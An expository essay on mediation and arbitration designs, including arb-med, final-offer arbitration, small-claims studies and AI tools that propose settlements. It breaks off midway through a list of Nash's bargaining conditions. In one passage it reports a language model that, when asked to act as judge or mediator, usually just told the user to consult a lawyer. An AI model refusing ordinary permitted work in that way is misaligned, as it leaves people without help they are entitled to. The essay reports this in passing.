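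The Australian rules also require the arbitrator to disclose any confidential information from the mediation that seems material to the ruling. The other side can then respond to it, but a party who knows the rule has good reason to say less during the mediation.

Another safeguard is to hold no private meetings. Stipanowich, while serving as arbitrator in a case, mediated the valuation part without them, after the parties had waived any right to challenge his later award because he had mediated. They settled the valuation within a couple of hours. The drawback is that disputants suggest fewer new ideas in joint sessions. In Buffalo, they offered new proposals in 3.2% of their remarks in joint sessions, compared with 5.6% in private.

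A more thorough solution is to use two people, a mediator and an arbitrator. In the American Arbitration Association's *Med + Arb*, the arbitrator sees only what the parties have agreed to share, such as their formal claims and position papers, and may attend the opening statements. The mediator must not pass on offers, counteroffers or impressions of the parties. To prevent accidental disclosure, the mediator can insist that the parties' lawyers be present whenever the mediator and arbitrator talk. The separation is sound, though the association recommends paying for case administration, a service it sells.

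In a 2014 survey, 50 of the 74 mediators who had played both roles called their experience generally satisfactory, but the survey did not include the parties. One neutral told Stipanowich that of about ten arbitrations that had paused for mediation, only one had to resume. If that is typical, tainted rulings are rare because few cases reach a ruling, but parties face pressure to settle in every case.

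### Arb-med and the sealed envelope

Arb-med reverses the order. Lu (2022), in *Med-Arb and Arb-Med*, describes the steps:

1. The arbitrator hears the whole case and writes the ruling.
2. The ruling goes into a sealed envelope, and the parties don't learn what it says.
3. The parties try to settle through mediation.
4. If they fail, they open the envelope and the ruling binds them.

Nothing a party admits in the mediation can change a ruling that is already written. In one of the AI cases described later, the sealed figure came from ChatGPT.

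Sealing the ruling creates its own problems, especially when the mediator wrote it. The parties may hear each of the mediator's suggestions as a hint about the ruling. The American Arbitration Association adds that the mediator may push the parties towards the sealed result, perhaps without meaning to. A mediator who learns something new and realises that the ruling is wrong might also push for any settlement, to keep the envelope shut. A later section covers a Hong Kong case about apparent bias of this general kind.

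The parties also pay for a full arbitration that they may not need, though it may help them settle. Conlon, Moon and Ng compared the two procedures in a 2002 experiment, and according to Wolters Kluwer, disputants under arb-med settled more often in the mediation phase and reached settlements with a higher joint benefit. Parties seem to concentrate more on settling when a ruling they haven't seen already exists and can't be influenced, perhaps because they no longer have anyone to impress.

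### One AI as two neutrals

The same AI model can run as separate instances that don't share a conversation. One instance could mediate and read what each flatmate says in confidence. Another could make the ruling, provided it is given only material that both flatmates have seen.

This deals with leaked confidences better than any promise by a human arbitrator. A judge who hears a settlement demand has to try to forget it, but the ruling instance never receives it, and an auditor could confirm that from the logs. It also removes most of the objections to arb-med. A sealed ruling takes almost no effort to produce, and the mediating instance need not be shown it, so it can't leak the result or push towards it. Sealing the first ruling also stops anyone from rerunning the model until it gives an answer they like, which is tempting when the same prompt can produce different recommendations.

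But two instances of one model are not independent in the way two people are. If the model tends to favour whoever tells their story first, both instances will probably do so. The mediating instance can also guess quite well how the other will rule, so the parties may reasonably treat its suggestions as a forecast of the ruling. A flatmate could even put the case to the same model privately before the mediation and learn the likely result.

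The parties also have to take the separation on trust. They can't see whether the company running the system has a shared memory switched on, or whether a summary passed to the ruling instance includes a remark that one side "was willing to accept half". Showing both parties the exact file that the ruling instance will read is an easy equivalent to having the lawyers present when the neutrals talk.

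Separating the two roles may also reduce the good behaviour seen in Buffalo, where the gains were smaller when someone other than the mediator would rule. Mediators were also less involved under that arrangement, but this is a smaller worry with AI. People may make less effort when someone else will finish the job, whereas a model has no obvious reason to do so unless its prompt mentions the second instance.

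### Why splitting the difference stalls the talks

Splitting the difference rewards exaggerated demands. If one flatmate offers nothing and the other raises a claim on the deposit from $60 to $100, the midpoint rises from $30 to $50. Splitting the difference can also spoil the mediation before any ruling is made.

The same arithmetic makes concessions risky. A flatmate who starts at $100 and comes down to $60 to get the talks moving will lose $20 if they fail, because the ruling drops from $50 to $30. Every dollar conceded costs 50 cents unless it brings an agreement. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep their opening positions and wait for the ruling, a problem known as the chilling effect.

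A neutral can weaken this incentive by paying less attention to offers that are far apart. Dickinson and Hunnicutt (2010), in *Nonbinding Recommendations*, programmed a computer arbitrator to do so. Its rule was:

award = (1 − g) × midpoint of the two offers + g × the arbitrator's own view

Here g is the gap between the offers divided by the whole range in dispute. When the offers are close, the midpoint gets most of the weight, and when they are at opposite extremes, the arbitrator ignores them. Say the range is $0 to $100, the other side offers nothing and the arbitrator privately favours $30. Demanding $60 then yields $30, and so does demanding $100. The best possible exaggeration, $80, yields $32, so the gain from exaggerating has shrunk from $20 to $2.

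Dickinson and Hunnicutt had 77 pairs of people bargain over $2 in three-minute rounds, typing only numbers. When the arbitrator ignored their final offers, 40% of rounds ended in a ruling, compared with 50% under the formula. The difference is in the direction expected from the chilling effect, but it could easily be chance. The experiment did not test a plain midpoint rule, which rewards exaggeration far more.

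Whether there was an arbitrator at all made a larger difference. In rounds without one, a pair that failed to agree lost the whole $2, and only 11% failed. Rulings were free, so people had much less reason to settle when one was available. The prospect of a ruling made people more cooperative in Buffalo, but there a failed mediation only ended the hearing, whereas in the laboratory the pair lost their money. A possible ruling therefore encourages people to settle if they would otherwise lose little by failing to agree, but discourages them if failing to agree would be worse for them than the ruling. Flatmates who would otherwise just go on arguing are more like the people in Buffalo, although an AI's ruling would be free, like the computer's.

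### Choosing one side's final offer

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, normally the one closer to the arbitrator's own view, rather than a figure in between. Major League Baseball has used this method since the 1970s, and since 2022 it has settled some disputes over medical bills in the United States.

Suppose the offer in the deposit dispute is $0 and the arbitrator privately thinks $40 is right. A demand of $60 is $20 away from that figure and the offer is $40 away, so the arbitrator picks the demand and the flatmate gets $60. A demand of $100 is $60 away, so the arbitrator picks the offer and the flatmate gets nothing. Raising the demand from $60 to $100 therefore loses the flatmate $60, whereas it gained $20 under the midpoint rule.

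A party can still gain by exaggerating moderately. Against an offer of $0, any demand below $80 would win, which gives the other side a strong reason to offer more than nothing. The offers also need not converge when the parties are unsure what the arbitrator thinks. If they know only that the arbitrator's view is equally likely to be any figure between $50 and $300, the best final offers are $50 and $300. A more extreme offer would lose too often, while a more moderate one would concede too much. The procedure therefore keeps demands within the range that the arbitrator might plausibly favour, but does not necessarily make them modest.

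Final-offer arbitration can also force a bad ruling. If a contract entitles the flatmate to exactly $40 and the final offers are $0 and $70, the arbitrator has to award $70, the closer of the two. The method is better suited to disputes about how much something is worth than to disputes with a right answer.

Whether the procedure helps people settle seems to depend mostly on when the talks take place. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) had 204 students take part in 1,530 negotiations, in each of which one student had a claim against another. A third of the claims were strong, worth $3.75 on average in a conventional ruling, and the rest were weak, worth $1.75. Only the claimant knew which kind it was. The other student made a single settlement offer, and if the claimant refused it, arbitration cost each of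 them 75 cents.

| Procedure | Predicted to end in a ruling | Ended in a ruling | Settlement offers too low for even a weak claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional arbitration | 33% | 41% | 5% |
| Final offers, submitted after the talks | 33% | 56% | 35% |
| Final offers, submitted before the talks | 25% | 37% | 11% |

The figure in the second row is high because many students overlooked an incentive to refuse settlement. Refusing made a claimant's case look strong, so the other student had reason to respond with a generous final offer. Even a weak claimant should therefore have held out for at least $1.80, compared with $1.00 under conventional arbitration, but 27% of the students' settlement offers fell between $1.00 and $1.79. Students made far fewer such mistakes when both final offers had already been made. The difference between 37% and 41% was not statistically significant.

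Four earlier experiments reviewed by Dorobiala and colleagues had found final-offer arbitration worse than conventional arbitration by 5 to 12 points, but in all of them the talks came first. None of this shows that final offers remove the chilling effect. The conventional arbitrator in the 2024 experiment drew a figure without looking at the parties' demands, so neither party could gain by exaggerating. An AI using final-offer arbitration should at least collect both final offers, show them to both parties and leave time for talks before it chooses.

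### A suggestion before the ruling

Dickinson and Hunnicutt also tested a non-binding stage. Halfway through some rounds, the computer showed both bargainers a suggested figure, and in one version they knew the arbitrator would give it no weight. That cut the share of rounds ending in a ruling from 50% to 36%, though the evidence is suggestive rather than firm (p = 0.06).

The likely reason is that people are too optimistic about rulings. In a related experiment with the same set-up, bargainers had to predict the arbitrator's average on a scale where buyers wanted low numbers and sellers wanted high ones. Buyers expected 484 and sellers 516, even though the instructions told them the average was 500. A suggestion drawn from the same source as the rulings makes such expectations more realistic. When there was no arbitrator, and so no ruling to misjudge, 11% of rounds failed with or without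 the suggestion. If people had simply settled on any number they were given, the suggestion should have helped there too.

An AI could easily copy this by giving both flatmates a frank estimate of the likely ruling and then letting them talk. The estimate has to be honest to work in the same way. The computer drew its suggestions from the same distribution as its rulings. If an AI expected to rule for one side but suggested an even split because that sounds agreeable, it would be replacing one mistaken forecast with another.

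## Small-claims courts: whether agreements last and whether suggesting terms helps

Agreements in laboratory studies are always carried out, because the experimenter pays both sides. Outside the laboratory, a flatmate who agrees to return $50 of the deposit still has to hand it over. Small-claims courts hear disputes over modest sums under simplified rules. Researchers have followed people for months after their cases to find out whether agreements hold better than rulings, and whether it matters if the terms came from the mediator or from the parties.

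### Who pays

Maine began offering mediation in some of its small-claims courts in 1977, at first using humanities academics as volunteer mediators. In *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, McEwen and Maiman (1984) examined 316 cases from six courts in which the defendant ended up owing something. They interviewed the parties a month or two after the case. If the defendant had not yet paid in full, they called again six to eighteen months after the case.

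| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in mediation | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Agreement the parties negotiated alone | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Judgment after a failed mediation | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

Defendants paid mediated debts in full nearly twice as often as judgments in cases that had not been mediated. The gap was wide for both businesses (90% against 59%) and individuals (73% against 36%). McEwen and Maiman attributed it mainly to consent, arguing that people feel more bound by terms they could have refused. But parties who negotiated without a mediator had also consented, and fewer than half of those defendants paid in full. That group had only 29 defendants, and some may have owed instalments that were not yet due.

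McEwen and Maiman could check whether people who choose mediation are simply more cooperative, because the courts often gave the parties no choice. Some judges sent every contested case to a mediator, and on some days no mediator was available. Defendants paid in full after 82% of the agreements reached in mediation the parties had chosen, and after 78% of those reached in mediation the court had required.

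That still leaves out the people who tried mediation and failed to agree, who may be the worst payers. With their cases included, 75% of the 56 cases that went to mediation without the parties having a choice ended in full payment, through either an agreement or a later judgment. The figure was 44% for the 73 cases that went to trial without a choice. The judges did not assign cases at random, but this is about as close to a fair test as the Maine data allow. The comparison is still biased toward mediation, because a defendant who wins at trial owes nothing and drops out of the figures, while the same defendant in mediation might agree to pay a small sum, which is easy to pay.

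Mediated debts were smaller, averaging 55% of the original claim compared with 80% for judgments. On a $100 claim, a $55 settlement with an 81% chance of full payment is worth about $44, and an $80 judgment with a 44.5% chance is worth about $36. If each partial payment covered half the debt, those values rise to $48 and $44. So a claimant who was sure to win something gained much less money from mediation than the payment rates suggest, and less than a claimant who might have lost outright.

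The terms of payment mattered too. About 35% of the mediated and negotiated settlements called for immediate payment, compared with 9% of judgments, and nearly everyone who agreed to pay immediately did so. Without immediate payment, 61% of the settlements and 44% of the judgments were paid in full. In 14 cases the claimant also had to do something, such as repair a faulty swimming pool before collecting the price, and the defendants in all 14 paid in full.

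After allowing for these terms, the size of the debt and the type of defendant, McEwen and Maiman still found that defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to pay at least something after an agreement than after a judgment. Among those who paid something, agreement made no reliable difference to whether they paid in full. A neutral who rules can therefore gain some of mediation's advantage. An AI could ask both flatmates how and when the loser could pay, and include those terms in its ruling, without steering anyone towards a settlement.

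### Which cases settle

Neil Vidmar, who studied another small-claims court, offered a different explanation. A defendant who admits owing part of the claim is more likely to settle, and may also be more likely to pay, whatever the procedure. Eleven years after the Maine article, Wissler tested this in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, using interviews from 221 cases in four courts around Boston. Of these, 72 had settled in mediation, 53 had gone to trial after mediation failed, and 96 had gone straight to trial.

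The cases differed as Vidmar expected. Defendants had denied owing anything in 45% of the settled cases, 62% of the failed mediations and 89% of the cases that went straight to trial. This difference makes mediation look more like compromise than it is. If a defendant admits owing $50 of a $100 claim and then agrees to pay $50, the agreement gives the claimant half the claim but none of the money in dispute. 56% of mediated outcomes and 27% of judgments gave the claimant between a quarter and three quarters of the whole claim. For the disputed part alone, the figures were 42% and 23%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

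Admitting liability made no significant difference to payment, so it could not explain a gap like the one in Maine. But in Boston there was hardly a gap to explain:

| How the case ended | Paid in full | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in mediation | 62% | 18% |
| Judgment after a failed mediation | 71% | 21% |
| Judgment without mediation | 60% | 31% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Wissler's interviews took place only 6 to 12 weeks after court, but the gap in Maine was already 73% to 35% at the first interview. In Boston, only 16% of people who went straight to trial in two of the courts, and 36% in the other two, agreed to take part, and reluctant payers may have stayed away. That can't fully explain the result, because people whose mediation had failed answered about as often as those who had settled, and their judgments had the highest rate of full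 payment. The safest reading of the two studies is that agreements hold at least as well as rulings, and in some courts much better.

In Boston, 77% of those who settled in mediation called the process fair, compared with 62% of those who went straight to trial. Even people whose mediation had failed rated it as fairer than the trial that followed. Ratings of the outcome did not differ reliably. Defendants who admitted owing part of the claim liked mediation much better than trial, but those who denied owing anything rated the two about the same.

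People who tried and failed to settle also ended up with a somewhat worse opinion of the other party, while those who settled came away with a better one. Failure was more likely when people had come to court to show they were right or to teach the other side a lesson. Before steering two flatmates toward an agreement, an AI can ask whether the one holding the deposit accepts owing any of it, and whether either of them mainly wants to hear who was right.

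### What mediators said in Maryland

Once both parties are willing to talk, a neutral third party can either ask them for terms or suggest some. Mediators' descriptions of their own style are a poor guide to which works better, because they don't always match what the mediators do. *What works in alternative dispute resolution* (Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, 2019) cites earlier research in which mediators who called themselves facilitative used evaluative methods, such as suggesting terms or predicting the court's decision, in up to a third of cases.

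Maryland's Administrative Office of the Courts therefore put observers in the room. Its *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) covers 116 sessions, with 269 participants, held at the courthouse on the day of trial. One observer coded what the neutral said and another coded the parties. The parties answered questionnaires just before and just after the session, and researchers reached 114 of them by telephone about four months later. After a year, they checked court records to see who had returned to have an outcome enforced.

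They then looked for kinds of remarks that tended to occur together, which gave three groups, and treated private meetings as a fourth:

- Reflecting: the neutral puts a party's feelings or underlying interests into words, as in "it sounds like you felt shocked when you received that cut off notice". This was rare, at about 4% of the neutral's remarks.
- Eliciting: the neutral asks the parties for solutions, sums up the ones they have raised, and asks how these would work for them.
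- Offering, or telling: the neutral gives opinions and promotes solutions of their own. In the follow-up analysis this group also includes legal assessments.
- Private meetings: the share of the session that the neutral spends with one side at a time, which averaged 8% and reached 71%.

A mediator could use all four in one session. The effects in the table are adjusted for the parties' attitudes and behaviour, whether anyone had called the police, and other features of the case. Bold figures are statistically significant.

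| Outcome | Reflecting | Eliciting | Offering | Private meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 0.39 | **1.21** | −0.14 | −2.98 |
| Parties understood each other and shared control | 0.21 | **0.33** | −0.08 | −0.68 |
| Neutral controlled the outcome and applied pressure | −0.15 | **−0.37** | 0.03 | **2.01** |
| Other party took responsibility or apologised | **0.36** | **0.59** | 0.18 | −0.50 |
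| Outcome was fair and workable | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.06 | **−1.58** |
| Months later: outcome was going well | 0.02 | 0.40 | **−0.42** | −1.52 |
| Months later: party had changed their approach to conflict | 0.00 | **0.83** | **−1.28** | 0.95 |
| Back in court for enforcement within a year | 0.13 | **−1.05** | 0.01 | **5.80** |

Most of these outcomes are composite scores with no natural unit, so the signs are more informative than the sizes. The first and last rows can be converted into odds. A one-point increase in the eliciting score, which is a large difference between mediators, multiplied the odds of agreement by about 3.4 and the odds of a return to court by about 0.35. The figures for private meetings look larger than the rest because they compare an entirely private session with an entirely joint one. Ten percentage points more private time multiplied the odds of a return to court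 by about 1.8.

Charkoudian and colleagues' main finding is that eliciting had the broadest benefits. But its link with agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When a neutral restated what the parties had agreed, or handed them the written agreement, the observers counted this as summing up solutions, which is part of eliciting. Sessions that ended in agreement would therefore score higher on eliciting even if the neutral's questions hadn't helped the parties agree. The lower rate of return to court is stronger evidence, because that analysis controlled for whether the parties had agreed.

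Neutrals who scored high on eliciting asked fewer open questions about how the parties saw the situation and concentrated on what should happen next. For an AI, asking "what would settle this for you?" is closer to what the Maryland mediators did than asking "how do you see the situation?"

Suggesting terms had no measurable effect on the day of the session, either on whether the parties reached an agreement or on how much pressure they reported. Months later, people whose neutral had suggested terms more often were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say they had changed how they dealt with conflict. They were no more likely to be back in court. Ratings collected only at the end of a chat with an AI would not capture a delayed effect like this.

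The evidence for that effect is thin. The report tested the four groups against 18 outcomes, so the two significant results for offering could easily have come up by chance. The satisfaction result only just reached significance, among 87 people, though the result for changing one's approach to conflict is firmer. Neutrals may also have offered more in disputes that were going badly in ways the observers could not code. And the Maryland programme favoured approaches that leave the ideas to the parties, so neutrals who pushed a solution may have been resorting to something they had little training in, and the observers did not record how well they did it.

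"Offering" also mixes several behaviors, including remarks about the neutral's own experiences, praise for both parties and even finishing someone's sentence. Opinions of this sort made up about 14% of the neutrals' remarks, and promoting their own solutions made up only 6%. Suggestions phrased as questions went into a separate category that did not group with offering. The Maryland results therefore provide little evidence about an AI mediator that asks whether the two sides would accept a return with the buyer paying the shipping. This gap matters because AI mediators propose trades far more often than human novices do.

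Private meetings are associated with worse results on every measure in the table except reaching agreement, where they made no significant difference. Part of the reason may be that mediators tend to separate people who are already fighting, and the researchers could adjust only for the hostility they measured. Still, the result should worry anyone designing an AI that talks to each flatmate in a separate chat, since those sessions would be entirely private, well beyond anything the observers saw. In Buffalo, disputants raised more new ideas in private, so a reasonable design might collect ideas separately and then bring both people into one conversation to discuss them.

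### The wider research on mediators' methods

One set of courts can't settle which method is best. Wissler (2017), in *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*, went through 47 studies for the American Bar Association, ranging from divorces and neighbourhood quarrels to union contracts. None of the seven kinds of technique in the review had the same effect everywhere, and a large share of the studies found no effect at all. Five of the seven bear on steering:

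| What the neutral does | Settlement | Parties' views and relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Presses or directs the parties | Usually more or no change, sometimes less | No change or worse |
| Recommends, suggests or evaluates | Usually more or no change | Better, worse or no change |
| Asks the parties for solutions | Usually more | Better or no change |
| Attends to emotions and relationships | Usually more or no change | Better or no change |
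| Holds private meetings during mediation | More in labour disputes, no change elsewhere | Usually no change or worse |

This evidence is more favorable to suggesting terms than the Maryland evidence. Suggesting terms sometimes produced more settlements, and the parties' reactions were mixed. Lawyers tended to like it or not mind. Pressuring the parties could also produce more settlements, but almost no study found that it improved their opinion of the mediator, the process or the outcome. An AI can therefore suggest terms with little risk of harm, provided it stops arguing for them once someone says no.

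In the review, asking for solutions again had the best results, with no negative effects in any study that examined it. But fewer studies examined it, and they probably include the Maryland data, so the review's agreement with those data is not independent support. The review also sorts results by whether each study found an effect, without pooling effect sizes. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and several that do will look like evidence that a method does nothing.

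Most of this research uses settlement as its main measure of success because it is easy to count. It is a poor measure for an AI that people have asked to rule. A settlement counts the same whether the neutral wore down a flatmate entitled to the whole deposit until they took half, or found a trade that both parties preferred to any ruling. A neutral who refused to rule until the parties agreed could have a settlement rate close to 100%. Payment, later satisfaction and returns to court are better measures, but they don't show whether someone gave up money that a correct ruling would have awarded them. To find that out, researchers would need a sealed ruling on each case to compare with the settlement.

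In all 47 studies, the neutral was also a person who met the parties face to face. People may feel more pressure to accept a suggestion from a volunteer across the table than one an AI makes in text, because refusing the volunteer means disappointing someone. But they could feel more pressure from the AI if they take its suggestion for the objectively right answer. The courtroom research doesn't show which is the case.

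### Suggestions in the laboratory

Courts rarely assign mediators' methods at random, but experimenters can decide who gets suggestions. In a laboratory experiment on conciliation, pairs of "litigants" bargained freely over how to divide a loss. If they failed to agree, a randomly drawn judgment divided it. Some pairs also had a conciliator, another participant who could suggest a nonbinding division.

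Of 1,670 bargains, 29% failed, and having a conciliator made no significant difference to that rate. The estimates make a reduction of more than about 7 percentage points unlikely. The conciliators didn't change the average terms either, but pairs with a conciliator needed fewer offers and reached agreement sooner. Agreements were also more equal with a conciliator when both people were selfish, as measured by a separate test of how they shared money.

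Dickinson and Hunnicutt's computer suggestions seemed to do more to prevent rulings than the human conciliators' suggestions did, perhaps because they forecast the ruling. The conciliators' suggestions were closer to an equal split. For each euro that the coming judgment differed from an equal split, their first suggestion differed by only about 47 cents. A litigant who knew that the judgment would be favourable had no reason to accept such a suggestion.

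If this is right, an AI's suggestion does most to prevent a ruling when it corrects a mistaken expectation of what the ruling would be. A suggestion that only splits the difference might still get two people to the same deal sooner, though saving time matters less in a chat that takes minutes than in a hearing that takes all afternoon. But the laboratory litigants had only one sum to divide, so no suggestion could have shown them a trade between issues they valued differently.

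The conciliators' attitudes to sharing also affected whether pairs agreed and on what terms. In a court with dozens of mediators, these attitudes vary, so their effects partly cancel out across cases. If a marketplace used one AI model for all its refund disputes, the same attitude would affect every case.

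## Two cases in which AI named the terms of a settlement

A landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor of a lease, the person who had promised to pay if the tenant didn't. The guarantor refused to pay more than $120,000. Their mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what number to propose, and it suggested $275,000. Sankary thought the tenant's side would never pay that much, so he kept the figure to himself. He asked the lawyers whether their clients would accept it, unseen, if they couldn't agree on a figure of their own. Both clients said yes and went back to bargaining. The tenant's side eventually offered $270,000, and the landlord took it. They asked for ChatGPT's number only after signing, and both were still satisfied with their deal. *AI Mediation*, a page from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, retells this story from an article by Sonja Weisheit and Christoph Salger.

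This looks like arb-med with ChatGPT's figure in the sealed envelope, except that ChatGPT never heard the two sides and had only what Sankary typed. Sankary also asked it for a number to propose, not for the amount the landlord was owed. So the two sides made a suggested settlement binding without knowing what it was based on, though they did consent to it, unlike the parties to an imposed compromise.

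They came strikingly close to a number they had never seen, within $5,000, but there are ordinary explanations. ChatGPT's figure was exactly half the claim, and a lawyer guessing at a chatbot's answer could easily have thought of half. Sankary also knew the figure throughout and may have given it away. The Program on Negotiation credits the parties' wish not to leave the matter to ChatGPT. That may be right, but an unseen figure from a retired judge might have worked just as well, and we can't tell from one success how often the method would work.

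### Twelve disputes that had already settled

Another mediator tried a model on a larger set of cases. When he simply asked a language model to act as a judge, arbitrator or mediator, it usually told him to consult a lawyer, writes Greig (2025), in *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* He got further with a series of prompts that took the model through the case in steps:

1. Summarise the dispute.
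2. Work out the possible outcomes at trial.
3. Estimate the probability of each outcome.
4. Multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected value of a trial.
5. Suggest a settlement figure.

Greig ran this on twelve anonymised disputes. In each, the model's figure was within 10% of the sum the parties had settled for after what he describes as months of negotiation and hours of mediation.

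The result is less impressive than it sounds, because Greig reached it only after refining the prompts, and he does not mention testing them on new disputes. Prompts adjusted to fit twelve known answers may do worse on other cases. He also gives no baseline. If most of the disputes settled near half the claim, always guessing half would have scored well too, and the case papers may have contained earlier offers that narrowed the range. He is building a service called Claudius ADR on the same approach, so he has a reason to want it to work. A better test would be to fix the prompts, run them on disputes that are still open, and keep the AI's figures sealed until the parties settle.

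Even a perfect score would only show that the model can predict settlements. A claimant who is owed $100,000 but can't afford a trial might settle for $40,000, and a good model would predict $40,000. A mediator could use that number, but an AI that two people have asked to rule should not, because it would be awarding the claimant less for being poor.

Greig doubts that people would accept such a number yet. A long day of bargaining helps persuade parties that a late-night offer is the best they will get, but a figure from a machine seems to come from nowhere. He plans to show them a short report on their dispute, then a fuller analysis, and only then a figure. He also suggests starting with construction disputes, where an adjudicator's decision can bind the parties temporarily so that building can continue, and a court or arbitrator can overturn it later.

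### When a settlement zone exists

The expected value of a trial also explains why people settle. Suppose a claimant will either win a sum D or get nothing. The claimant puts the chance of winning at p, and the respondent puts it at q. Each side pays its own costs.

The claimant accepts at least: pD − the claimant's costs

The respondent pays at most: qD + the respondent's costs

A settlement zone exists if the first figure is no higher than the second, which is the same as saying:

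(p − q) × D ≤ both sides' costs added together

The left side is the value, in money, of the parties' disagreement about their chances. The right side is the cost of finding out who is correct. People settle when that cost is greater than the amount on the left.

Nobody has published what the landlord and the guarantor believed or what a trial would have cost them. The first row of this table uses invented values that produce a zone around the real figures: p = 60%, q = 40% and costs of $60,000 each. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

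| Case | Landlord accepts at least | Guarantor pays at most | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of $60,000 each | $270,000 | $280,000 | $10,000 wide |
| The landlord's belief rises to 62% | $281,000 | $280,000 | None |
| The loser pays both sides' costs | $282,000 | $268,000 | None |
| Costs of $500 each | $329,500 | $220,500 | None |

Each side thinks it will probably win, so it expects the other side to pay everyone's costs. That explains the third row, which may be surprising because the threat of paying those costs sounds like a reason to settle.

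The last row is the relevant one for AI, because AI rulings are already sold at that price. DecisionLayer offers an AI arbitration decision in seven days for a flat $500. One of its makers compared that with the $30,000 or $40,000 that a lawyer and arbitration fees would otherwise cost, in a reply to *Show HN*, a post by the user sanity on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The landlord and guarantor could differ by almost 22 percentage points about the landlord's chances and still settle if each faced costs of $60,000, but by less than a fifth of one point if each faced costs of $500.

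With costs that low, the main reason left to settle a dispute over a single sum is dislike of risk. Suppose both sides think the landlord has a 50% chance of winning, which makes the claim worth $275,000. If the landlord would accept $20,000 less and the guarantor would pay $20,000 more to avoid the risk of a ruling, any settlement from $255,000 to $295,000 suits both, even if the ruling is free. But if they hold the beliefs in the table, they would settle only if avoiding that risk were worth at least $110,000 to them combined.

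Something like this probably happened in the lease dispute. Once both sides had accepted ChatGPT's number as the fallback, failing to agree would not have added to their legal fees, so saving fees can't explain why they then settled. Either they disliked the risk, or each feared that the number would be better for the other.

An AI's rulings could also become so predictable that settling no longer avoids any risk. If both flatmates can put their case to the model beforehand and get the answer it will give, p equals q, and a settlement over one sum can only match the ruling. Trading concessions across several issues can still benefit both, unless the ruling would give one side everything it wants.

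### Each side's own chatbot

In the second row of the table, a little extra optimism is enough to close a narrow zone, and many people now get their estimate of p from a chatbot. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Clio, a legal software company, in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer.

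Lawyers say AI advice is raising their clients' expectations. Robert (2026) reported in November, in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, that clients at an Ohio firm have told their lawyers what outcome to expect based on AI advice that contradicted the lawyers' own. An employment lawyer in Ontario has had frank conversations with clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers. Attorneys complain in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* that AI has made cases harder to resolve by giving litigants unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law.

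These complaints come from people whose advice competes with the chatbots', and none includes a count of settlements before and after chatbots came into use. Chatbots presumably also talk some people out of hopeless claims, and those people never reach a lawyer's office. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because each chatbot gets only one side's account. Davies gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract. A lawyer would want to know what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay, but she may never think to mention it to a chatbot. The supplier will certainly mention it to its own chatbot, so two honest models can raise p and lower q at the same time.

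A single forecast made from both sides' papers and shown to both should do the opposite, as the computer's suggestions seemed to do in the laboratory. Greig's prompts produce such a forecast. Adri, an AI mediator for common low-value disputes, asks each party in private about events, dates, documents and what a resolution would look like, but according to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, it does no legal analysis and doesn't estimate how a case would turn out. This protects Adri from seeming to take sides. But if both parties arrive 60% or 70% sure of winning an argument over one sum, they have no common ground until something changes their minds.

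### How Mediator.ai drafts an agreement

Greig's model predicts a number from the case papers, while Mediator.ai starts from what each party wants. EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* dates Mediator.ai's launch to April 20, 2026 and names Ian Clarke as its founder. Clarke also created Freenet, a network designed to resist censorship.

Clarke, who writes on Hacker News as sanity, got the idea when he and his then fiancée hired a mediator to help with a prenuptial agreement. He found the meetings useful but wanted a systematic way to get from them to final terms. The mathematician John Nash had published such a method in 1950. It requires a utility function for each party, which is a rule that scores any set of terms by how good they are for that party. Even experts struggle to write one for a complicated deal. Clarke concluded that language models are poor at producing these scores directly but good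 at judging which of two drafts a person would prefer.

Mediator.ai works roughly like this:

1. A language model interviews each party about their preferences.
2. The model compares draft agreements from each party's point of view, and the software estimates utilities from the comparisons. Chess ratings work on a similar principle: nobody measures skill directly, but enough results between pairs of players give every player a number.
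3. A genetic algorithm improves the drafts. It keeps those that score well, combines and alters them, scores the new ones and repeats.
4. The parties get the best draft, and either of them can reject it.

This makes Mediator.ai a mediator that proposes terms. It doesn't rule, and its users haven't asked it to.

In its demonstration case, Maya and Daniel start a bakery and agree to share it equally. A year and a half later, Daniel has taken a second job, which pays the rent on the flat they share, and Maya wants 70% of the business. The proposed agreement gives Maya 60% and Daniel 40%, and lets them return to equal shares if Daniel commits to the bakery again. Several readers of the launch post objected that this just splits the difference between her demand and the original deal.

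Whether Daniel should accept depends on what happens if he refuses. If a court or an arbitrator would enforce the equal split, he has no reason to take 40%, whatever his preferences are. If Maya would leave and the bakery would close, he is better off taking 40%. Even if the interviews recorded both people's wishes perfectly, the software could still propose the wrong deal if it made the wrong assumption about what would happen without one.

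### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's rule builds that alternative into the formula. Write u₁ and u₂ for what a deal is worth to each party, and d₁ and d₂ for what each gets at the disagreement point. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, choose the one that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

A deal that gives one side no gain scores zero, however well the other side does. The product also rises faster when the extra point goes to whoever has gained less so far. Nash did not pick the formula because it looked fair, however. He listed four conditions and proved that only this rule meets all of them:

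- Efficiency: no other available deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one side's points by ten, or adding a constant to them, changes nothing.
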